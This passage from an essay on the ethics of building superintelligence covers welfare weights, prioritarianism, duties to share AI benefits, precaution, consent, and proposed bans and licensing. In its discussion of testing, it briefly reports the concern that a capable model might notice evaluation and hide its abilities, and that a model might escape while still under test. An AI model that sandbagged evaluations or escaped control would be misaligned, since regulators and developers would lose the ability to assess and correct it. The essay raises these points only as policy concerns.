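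OMB asked nine experts to review its draft. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025) concludes that they mostly thought the changes on distribution were unwise, though this is one reader's summary of their reviews.

According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the guidance applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to most final rules from 1 January 2025. On 31 January, President Trump signed *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), an executive order requiring OMB to bring back the 2003 version, and OMB withdrew the new one in February. In April, OMB's director also replaced the 2023 guidance on federal spending with the 1992 version (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). Agencies had so little time to use the weights that we can't tell how many decisions they would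 have changed.

Britain still uses these weights. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the manual for judging public spending, sets the exponent at 1.3 and requires officials to show weighted and unweighted results together. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* cites estimates from 1.0 to 1.5 and uses 1.0 to compare people now with richer people in the future. The Treasury therefore assumes that the value of extra money falls faster as income rises when it compares people today than when it compares generations, which is hard to justify.

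Weights would matter far more between countries than within them. If the reference is the world's average consumption of $22 a day and the exponent is 1.4, a dollar counts about 16 times as much for someone on $3.00 a day as for someone on the average, and about 76 times as much as for someone on $66. But the British formula uses the national median as its reference, and OMB said only that rules with an international scope might need a different approach. Neither government has said how it would count the loss to a worker in Malawi who lost a job to an American company's AI.

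### Priority for the worse off

These weights reflect the diminishing value of money, since an extra $100 usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Prioritarianism adds the moral view that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is. Bostrom illustrates the difference with a rich person who has run out of cash and needs a taxi home. That person might benefit from $100 as much as a poor person would, but a prioritarian would still rather give the money to the poor person, who is worse off overall.

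Suppose we could measure well-being in points, and a poor person has 4 while a rich person has 9. A medicine would give either of them one more point. Someone who just adds up well-being has no reason to prefer either patient. A prioritarian might instead add up the square roots of people's well-being, which makes the medicine worth 0.24 for the poor person (√5 − √4) and 0.16 for the rich person (√10 − √9). If the benefit were money, the poor person would also gain more well-being from the same amount, and a prioritarian would count both effects. A prioritarian should therefore use larger weights than OMB did.

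A prioritarian doesn't value equality for its own sake, and so sees nothing good in reducing the rich person from 9 points to 4, although that would make the two equal. But a prioritarian will sometimes accept a smaller total benefit, for instance by giving the poor person 0.7 points rather than giving the rich person 1. Someone who cares only about the total will call that a waste. Many people would probably accept some reduction in the total to help the poor person, but no measurement could show that the square root gives the right amount.

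### Would priority for the poor favour an earlier launch?

Bostrom argues that prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the interests of the worse off, favors building superintelligence sooner than his other models suggest. People who are poor, ill or old have less to lose if it goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well, and the old and the ill may not live to see a later, safer launch.

Bostrom considers the objection that poor countries have young populations, who can wait longer. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in remaining life expectancy among people now alive is much smaller, because so many people in poor countries are young. Bostrom says that people in rich countries still have more years left on average.

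One could count young people as worse off because they have had less life so far, which would favour waiting. Bostrom rejects this view with the example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die of a disease at 30, when there is only one dose of a treatment that would let either live to 50. The 10-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim to it. Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare total lifespans. In rich countries, this also favours an earlier launch, because children will benefit from decades of further medical progress and can expect longer lives than most older people. He leaves the answer open for poor countries, where many infants die.

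The argument assumes that badly off people would share in the benefits. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the country that leads in AI might gain more than others, but sets that question aside. The question matters a great deal because the benefits might go mostly to the rich, even though a catastrophe would kill rich and poor alike.

Suppose a rich person has 50 years left at a quality of 0.9, equivalent to 45 years at full quality, and a poor person has 30 years left at a quality of 0.5, equivalent to 15. A successful superintelligence would raise the rich person's total to 60. The poor person could gain the full 45 years needed to reach 60, or only a fraction of them. Whatever the poor person gains, the rich person should accept a risk of death of up to 25 percent. The table gives the highest acceptable risk for the poor person and for someone deciding on behalf of both.

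| Share of the 45 years that the poor person receives | Poor person alone | Both, counted equally | Both, counting the poor person double |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75% | 50% | 58% |
| One ninth | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| None | 0% | 20% | 17% |

Giving priority to the worse off raises the acceptable risk and favours an earlier launch if the poor person gets the full improvement, as Bostrom argues. If the poor person gets nothing, it lowers the acceptable risk, because they would face the danger without any benefit. The two effects balance when the poor person gets one ninth of the improvement.

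Bostrom's argument therefore doesn't require equal shares. If Amodei is right that about half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within a decade, the poor's share of the medical benefits would be large enough for the argument to hold. But if AI also took away poor people's wages, as Korinek and Stiglitz fear, it could leave them worse off overall, and giving priority to the poor would then be a reason not to launch it.

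Waiting might also increase the share. With a 20 percent risk and a one-ninth share, the poor person in the example can expect an average of 16 years of full quality. If two years of negotiation raised the share to a half, the average would be about 29 years, even allowing for the chance of dying during the wait. Bostrom's models include the effect of safety research during a delay, but not the effect of an agreement on sharing. Such an agreement might never come, and then the poor would have waited without benefit.

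His argument is most convincing for old and sick people in rich countries, who would probably get new treatments soon. They are worse off than their neighbours, but most are not among the worst off in the world.

### Do the poor have a claim to a share?

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technologies, including people who did nothing to develop them. They mean a benefit people can actually use, not just an opportunity. Both work at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to share these benefits, though they write that the views are their own.

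Gabriel and Kasirzadeh begin with two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps for difficult births. To protect their business, they hid the instrument from other practitioners for more than three generations. In 1723 the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn published a similar device he had invented independently, and within a decade forceps were part of standard practice. By contrast, when Nils Bohlin invented the three-point seat belt at Volvo in 1959, the company let other manufacturers use the patent for free. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite estimates that the belt has saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

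The comparison is slightly unfair to the Chamberlens, because they made their living delivering babies, while Volvo could give away its seat belt design and still sell cars. Even so, it would be hard to justify a century of avoidable deaths by the need to protect one family's income.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument from human rights starts with the Universal Declaration of 1948, which includes a right to share in the benefits of science. But they rely on narrower rights, such as those to food, health and education, and argue that people can claim a technology when it is the only way, or the best feasible way, to secure those rights. One objection is that this claim no longer applies once people have what they need. They accept that, but reply that many people are still far from that point and that a decent minimum rises as technology improves. They also say that when governments fail in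 their duties, the responsibility can pass to companies able to help. They are less convincing when they say that technology has advantages over money because foreign aid comes with conditions and distortions. Cash paid directly to poor households avoids many of those problems.

Beneficence, the duty to do good, has no such upper limit. If people can do something extraordinarily good at little cost to themselves, they ought to do it. Building advanced AI is very expensive, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost should be judged relative to the benefit. That makes the principle much more demanding, since it could require a company to give up $50 billion to do a trillion dollars' worth of good. A better reply would be that once a company has built a system, letting more people use it costs far less than building it. This is true of a small model that runs on a cheap phone, but less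 so of one that needs part of a data centre for hours.

A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before age five as a child born in a high-income country. The argument from the accident of birth is that it is unfair for people to be worse off through no fault of their own, and that those who control an important technology should use it to reduce the unfairness. Followers of the philosopher Robert Nozick might agree that the child is unlucky but deny that strangers owe the child anything unless they have done something wrong. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh have no decisive answer, but they reply that fairness matters in ordinary moral life and that the duty to share has other grounds.

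Shared knowledge is one of these. AI builds on logic that Leibniz and Boole worked out long before computers, on public research and schools, and on the labour of people such as today's miners and teachers. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that those who profit from this common effort should give something back. Nozick thought that people who passively receive a public benefit don't generally have to pay for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI companies actively gather public knowledge on an industrial scale to build their products.

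That is a good answer, but it supports a debt only to contributors, and a baby or a fisherman on a remote island may have contributed nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that nobody could trace every contribution, so sharing with everyone is the most practical way to give contributors what they are owed. Sharing with everyone may be a sensible policy, but this argument doesn't show that the fisherman has a claim. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that giving everyone a claim might require another premise, such as that humanity owns the earth's natural resources in common.

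Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument from global economic justice avoids this difficulty, because almost everyone lives under the rules of the world economy and few people can opt out. They hold that a system with so much power over people's lives has to meet standards of justice, as a state does. They criticise trade rules that shelter industries in rich countries, and rules that let whoever controls a country sell its natural resources. Philosophers disagree about how demanding justice is across borders, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the present system fails even the weaker standards, since about 650 million people go hungry. They add that companies share the duty to repair the system if they benefit from it and are able to help. This argument is stronger than the one from birth, because it concerns rules that people impose on each other, but it applies to banks and oil companies as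 much as to AI developers.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh don't claim any one of the five is enough alone. They also allow inventors a fair return, and reject only the idea that inventors may keep all the benefits. They say "something significant" is due to everybody but don't say how much. Companies could provide it by giving a technology away, selling it at prices people can afford, or paying part of their profits into a trust for everyone alive.

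The claim also doesn't clearly require that people gain overall. In the earlier example, a cleaner might receive a free AI tutor worth $200 a year and lose $1,000 in wages. The cleaner would have benefited materially from AI but would still be worse off because of it. A stricter version would require a net gain for everyone. That is more than a Pareto improvement requires, since a change that enriched only the Chamberlens would qualify if it harmed nobody.

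### Not worth having, or badly shared?

The secret forceps were a Pareto improvement over having no forceps, because they saved some mothers and babies and made nobody worse off. They also pass the Kaldor-Hicks test and the weighted test. They look terrible only when compared with forceps that every doctor could use. So the forceps were worth having, but the Chamberlens distributed them very badly, and the right response was to publish the design.

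The same reasoning applies to an AI that produced new medicines for rich countries and left everyone else as they were. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh could rightly call that unjust, but the medicines could still be worth inventing. Their claim is about what developers owe once they have a technology that can be expected to do enormous good, depending on how people distribute and use it. It is not a test of whether developers should build the technology.

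The cleaning machine is a harder case, because without compensation it leaves the poor worse off than if nobody had invented it. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely compensation is. On the weighted totals, the machine does $1,502 of harm if the rich keep their gains and $1,210 of good if they compensate the poor, so it breaks even when the chance of compensation is about 55 percent. A government that wanted the machine could raise that chance by passing the tax before allowing the company to sell it. With superintelligence, many of the people who lost wages might live abroad, and the tax would help them only if rich countries sent them the money.

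## Who must prove a technology safe, and who must agree to the risk?

Promoters and critics of superintelligence disagree widely about its dangers and benefits, and nobody can yet show who is right. A government that has to act before this is settled needs a rule for doubtful cases. It can allow a technology until somebody shows it is harmful, or ban it until its makers show it is safe. The side that has to supply the evidence carries the burden of proof and loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

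### Medicines and software

Most countries require drug makers to prove that their medicines are safe. In 1937 an American company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The company had not tested whether the mixture was toxic, and no law required it to. The next year Congress made companies show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress also made companies show that their drugs worked. Regulators weigh the evidence of a drug's harms against the evidence of its benefits. They approve cancer drugs that make patients very ill, but they would refuse a hay fever pill with the same side effects.

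A software company can usually sell a new program without anyone's permission and fix faults as customers find them. This works well enough when a fault crashes a spreadsheet, because engineers can send everyone a correction within hours. Regulators do check software that flies aircraft or runs pacemakers, because a correction would come too late for the first victims. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) argues on similar grounds for compulsory vetting of the most capable AI models. He points out that the United States has long regulated products that affect many people's health and safety before they go on sale.

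Proving safety would be harder for AI developers than it is for drug companies. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, the company has good evidence that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, because at that rate a trial with no cases would occur only about 5 percent of the time (0.999^3,000). Nobody can collect such evidence about extinction, so AI developers instead test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping to make weapons.

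Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, thinks that developers must show convincingly that a model's risk is small before they release it, and that safety tests cannot show this. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet. A capable model may also notice that it is being tested and hide what it can do. And testers have to run the model inside the company before they know whether doing so is safe. The possibility of deception is a much more serious objection to relying on tests than incomplete coverage is. Drug trials cannot cover every patient either, and regulators accept that some rare side effects will appear only after approval, but a drug does not act differently because it is being tested.

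### Precaution without certainty

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting on doubtful evidence. Governments adopted a version of it in the Rio Declaration at a 1992 United Nations conference. The declaration states that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

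This takes away one excuse for doing nothing, but it does not specify how likely the damage must be or who bears the burden of proof. Both sides of the AI debate could use it. A critic could argue that uncertainty about extinction is no reason to postpone limits on AI, and someone who agrees with Eric Schmidt could argue that uncertainty about whether AI will help the climate is no reason to postpone building it.

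In *A Core Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) defended a narrower version based on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Used everywhere, maximin gives absurd advice. The economist John Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker who can take a dull, badly paid job at home or fly to Chicago for a much better one. The plane might crash, so maximin favours the dull job, however small the chance of a crash. Gardiner therefore applied the rule only under four conditions, three of which he took from John Rawls:

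1. The people deciding have no reliable probabilities, or have good reason to distrust the ones they have.
2. They care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options they would reject have outcomes they could hardly accept.
4. The outcomes they consider are realistic threats as well as imaginable ones.

The flight to Chicago fails, because airlines' accident rates are well known and the better job matters a lot to the person who wants it.

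Superintelligence clearly meets the condition about probabilities. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, quote the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent. These are informed guesses, with no record of earlier superintelligences to check them against.

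The threat is probably realistic enough too. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Researchers' fears can prove unfounded. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which we now know was impossible. They judged it very unlikely, but Häggström notes that their report, dated 1946, still called further work on the subject "highly desirable". They were right to take the possibility seriously until they had ruled it out, and nobody has ruled out an AI catastrophe.

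Almost everyone would find extinction unacceptable, but maximin favors caution only if the cautious option also has a better worst outcome. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2 percent risk of extinction from AI, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter". He reasons that other dangers could wipe people out anyway and that AI might save us from them. If an engineered virus might kill everyone while we wait, both options have the same worst outcome, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. A defender of Gardiner's principle can reply that extinction by virus is too unlikely to count as a realistic threat. But that reply relies on a judgment of probability, and maximin was supposed to work without one.

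The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. A healthy person with a comfortable income might care little about living better than now, but someone with a fatal illness would care a great deal, as would many people in extreme poverty. If narrower AI tools and cash transfers could cure that illness and end that poverty, people would be guaranteed a much higher minimum while waiting, and superintelligence would have less to add. So the precautionary case for waiting is much stronger if governments pay for those alternatives.

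### Delay has victims too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. Delaying a new drug prevents its side effects but lets people die whom it would have saved. A rule against any choice that might cause serious harm would therefore forbid both approving the drug and delaying it. Sunstein thought people miss this because they notice the dangers of new things more than the harms they are used to.

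The Philippine court that applied the precautionary principle to Golden Rice considered the crop's possible effects on health and the environment. Meanwhile, many Filipino children still lacked vitamin A, which the rice might have helped supply. The numbers are far larger for superintelligence, since a successful system might save millions of the people who now die each year of disease and old age.

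Gardiner's version avoids the paralysis because it compares worst outcomes instead of rejecting every option that has victims. Ordinary deaths are terrible, but they leave other people alive to look for cures. Sunstein himself favoured something similar, special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as the precautions do not cost too much or create grave risks of their own.

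This answer works if we judge outcomes for humanity as a whole. It is less convincing to a 90-year-old, for whom the worst outcome is death whether developers launch the system or wait. Bostrom models the choice from that person's point of view. Precaution mostly appeals to people who think the end of humanity is worse than eight billion separate deaths.

### Asking eight billion people

Even a government that has weighed the dangers correctly may lack the right to accept them for everyone else. Häggström imagines sitting in a taxi with two family members when a drawbridge begins to open. The driver asks whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. A sane passenger would refuse. Writing just before OpenAI released its GPT-5 model, Häggström objects that Sam Altman, unlike the driver, had asked few or none of the eight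 billion people whose lives he might be risking.

He grants that the cases differ, because AI could do vastly more good than save five minutes, and nobody knows the odds. He also doesn't think every risk needs permission, since even crossing the street has a tiny chance of starting a world war. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would mean 8,000 deaths on average. He takes that figure seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to strange conclusions.

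Häggström also warns against setting a separate risk limit for each release. If a 2 percent risk were acceptable for one model, it would presumably be acceptable for the next one and for rival companies' models. After 35 such releases, humanity's chance of having survived would be just under half (0.98^35 ≈ 0.49). Anyone who asks people to accept a risk should therefore tell them the total risk of the whole programme.

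Doctors need the informed consent of each patient, who can refuse. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has pointed out that this idea works badly for large projects, because if everyone had a veto, almost nothing that affects many people would go ahead. If just one person in a billion refused superintelligence, that would be about eight people, and any one of them could stop it. But if people cannot opt out, Hansson thinks it is wrong to call the arrangement informed consent.

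Häggström accepts this, and asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. In *Full speed ahead!* he goes further, asking for agreement from "a solid majority of the world's population". He complains that Bostrom's paper on when to launch does not mention consent. The complaint is fair, because the decision would affect everyone, but Bostrom was calculating what would be good for people, which is a separate question from who may decide.

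Requiring a solid majority is more workable than allowing a veto, but if the world required 60 percent approval, just over 40 percent could keep everyone waiting, including dying people who would gladly take the risk. Nobody voted for the status quo either, and people die from it every day. One reply is that killing people is worse than failing to save them. Most of us accept that in medicine, where a doctor may not kill one patient to develop a treatment for five others. The distinction is less clear for a ban, because a government that stops a company from developing a cure does more than fail to develop one itself.

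There is also no world election. In practice, only voters in the few countries that host the leading companies would have a say. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so if they alone voted to go ahead, the other 96 percent of the people at risk would have had no say. Voters often give little weight to outsiders, and the small sums that rich countries spend on foreign aid give little reason to expect that Americans would look after them. Even a worldwide vote would leave out children, and a 60 percent majority could expose 3.2 billion people to a danger they had rejected, perhaps for benefits that mostly went to the majority.

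### What each person could reasonably refuse

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory of contractualism offers a way to protect people whom a majority would outvote. It holds that an action is wrong if any principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time, so a small gain to each of a million people does not outweigh a terrible loss to one.

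Risk is hard for such a theory to handle. Decker points out in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that driving to work may kill somebody, so an action can't be wrong merely because it puts others at risk. In *Contractualism and Social Risk*, Johann Frick (2015) examined the problem by imagining a virus that will kill a million children unless the government vaccinates them. The government can produce only one of two vaccines. Vaccine A saves every child but leaves each with a permanent limp. Vaccine B gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying.

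| | Each child's prospects beforehand | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine A | Certain to live, with a limp | 1,000,000 children limp |
| Vaccine B | 99.9% chance of full health, 0.1% chance of death | About 999,000 are healthy and 1,000 are dead |

B is better for every child if we judge each child's prospects beforehand, which philosophers call the *ex ante* view. Most parents would probably accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of death to spare a child a lifelong limp. On the *ex post* view, we judge by who ends up harmed. About 1,000 children will die under B, and each loses far more than a child who limps, so a contractualist who takes this view has to choose A.

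Frick defended judging risks beforehand, partly because the other view would rule out much of ordinary life, including driving and flying, which are almost certain to kill someone in a large country. But he did not think a good average justifies every risk. If a genetic test showed in advance which 1,000 children B would fail to protect, those children would face certain death and could reasonably object.

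On Frick's view, building superintelligence must be justifiable to each person separately. Someone who can expect new medicines and a share of the income might have no complaint about a small risk. A cleaner who expects lower wages and none of the medicines would bear that risk without benefiting, and could reasonably object however much other people gain. An enforceable promise to share the benefits might remove that complaint, so whether developers may go ahead would depend partly on such a promise.

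Neither view explains why extinction seems especially bad, because contractualists weigh the complaints of individuals, and people who never come to exist have none. Suppose one technology carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and another is certain to kill 1 percent of the world, or 80 million people, chosen at random. Beforehand, each person faces the same 1 percent risk from either. Someone who judges by who ends up harmed may even find the second worse, because it is sure to leave victims with complaints, while the first has a 99 percent chance of leaving none. Many people would instead consider the risk of extinction worse.

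Hansson's own account, in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), begins with a right not to be put at risk by others. He thought this right could be overridden when the risk is part of a fair social practice that works to our advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger each other, but in exchange they can all travel. This answers Decker better than a comparison of death rates would. However, a family in Malawi would bear the risk from a Californian AI company without imposing a similar risk on it. On Hansson's account, the company could justify imposing this risk only if the family benefited under fair arrangements, which nothing currently guarantees.

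### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a short *Statement on Superintelligence* that combines a burden of proof with a demand for consent (text in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The signatories want governments to ban the development of superintelligence until the plan has "strong public buy-in" and scientists have reached a broad consensus that developers would proceed "safely and controllably".

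The signatories include the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. More than 32,000 people had signed when Zvi described the reaction in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, does not consider the proposal a ban in the usual sense, because it only asks for adequate safety measures.

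Almost every important term needs a definition. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin writes "most", a threshold that a system might reach years earlier. The signatories did not specify how many scientists make a consensus, or how small the risk must be to count as "safely", which cannot mean no risk at all. Zvi, who signed, thinks nobody could prove a superintelligence safe, and that developers should instead reduce the risk to an acceptable level. "Public" might mean Americans or all of humanity, and "strong" might mean 55 percent support or 80 percent.

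The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Zvi quotes, thinks the vagueness hides a serious problem. A worldwide ban would need a powerful global body to enforce it, and Ball does not see how existing research could continue under a ban that lasts until someone shows superintelligence is safe. Researchers may need to experiment on very capable systems to reach the consensus that would lift the ban. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". His comparison justifies signing a statement of principle, but it does not address Ball's point about research, because nobody had to employ children to learn whether child labour was harmful.

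Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty that would ban training any model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly fewer than it took to train some models widely available in 2025. Training runs above 10^22 operations would require approval and monitoring. Owners of more than 16 of the advanced chips used in AI would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because such methods could make even a small training run dangerous.

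The proposed treaty is far more definite about enforcement than about consent. It would be governed by a council that at first included only the United States and China, which together have about a fifth of the world's people. Scher and his colleagues want few parties so that the council can change the rules quickly. That is a good reason in an emergency, but it would mean that two governments decide whether to lift the ban.

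In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new federal department for AI (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A permanent ban would avoid having to define what counts as proof of safety or consent to the risk, but even overwhelming evidence of safety would not allow anyone to build a superintelligence unless Congress changed the law.

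### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is closer to the law on medicines. Schiff announced the bill in a press release on 3 December 2026 (Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing system, in which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the process, and independent organisations would check the models. In September, Schiff had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas for regulation (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

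The government already does something similar without a specific law. In 2026 OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, cites a report that the Trump administration approved a general release in July. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had not published its framework for such decisions, so it was unclear which models the framework covered. A law could at least make the rules public.

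A regulator that must approve models still has to decide how safe they must be. It might refuse any model with more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, or it might accept Aaronson's 2 percent. Scher and colleagues think a 10 percent chance of extinction is wildly out of line with other policies, since governments take strict measures against nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely. But a limit is of little use unless somebody can measure the risk, and Häggström's doubts about testing apply to independent checkers as much as to companies.

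Approval before release could also come too late, because a superintelligence might escape while its makers were still testing it. Hashim and colleagues prefer a rival draft, the SAFE AI Act, partly because it would require government evaluators to test models before companies used them internally, as well as before release. They add that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force.

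A licence also would not mean that the public had consented. Americans would have a say through the Congress they elect, but a regulator could approve a model that most of them opposed, and people in other countries would have no vote.

### What the public says

Polls suggest that Americans would not consent now. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults, about three quarters of whom wanted strong regulation and preferred oversight like that of medicines to industry self-regulation. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 percent thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34 percent wanted developers to wait until they could show it was safe and controllable.

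The pollster, Bryson Gillette, reports a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points in its presentation *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The institute has a clear interest in the result, and Tegmark exaggerated it when he said that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He counted everyone outside the 5 percent who supported unregulated development, which would include people with no opinion.

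Other pollsters have found similar attitudes. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, majorities in both parties preferred compulsory safety standards to deregulation, and 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* describes a University of Pennsylvania survey of 1,330 adults in which about two in three thought the government had done too little about AI. Republicans, Democrats and independents answered in roughly the same way.

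People can easily support an off switch when they aren't told of any drawback. A better test of consent would be to ask people, including the ill and poor as well as the comfortable, whether they would accept a stated risk of extinction for a stated chance of curing most diseases. Opinion could also change with the evidence. Only 30 percent of people in the institute's survey ruled out superhuman AI forever, so up to 70 percent of Americans might accept it if scientists came to agree that it was safe. Americans are only about 4 percent of the world's people, and the rest would also need to be asked.
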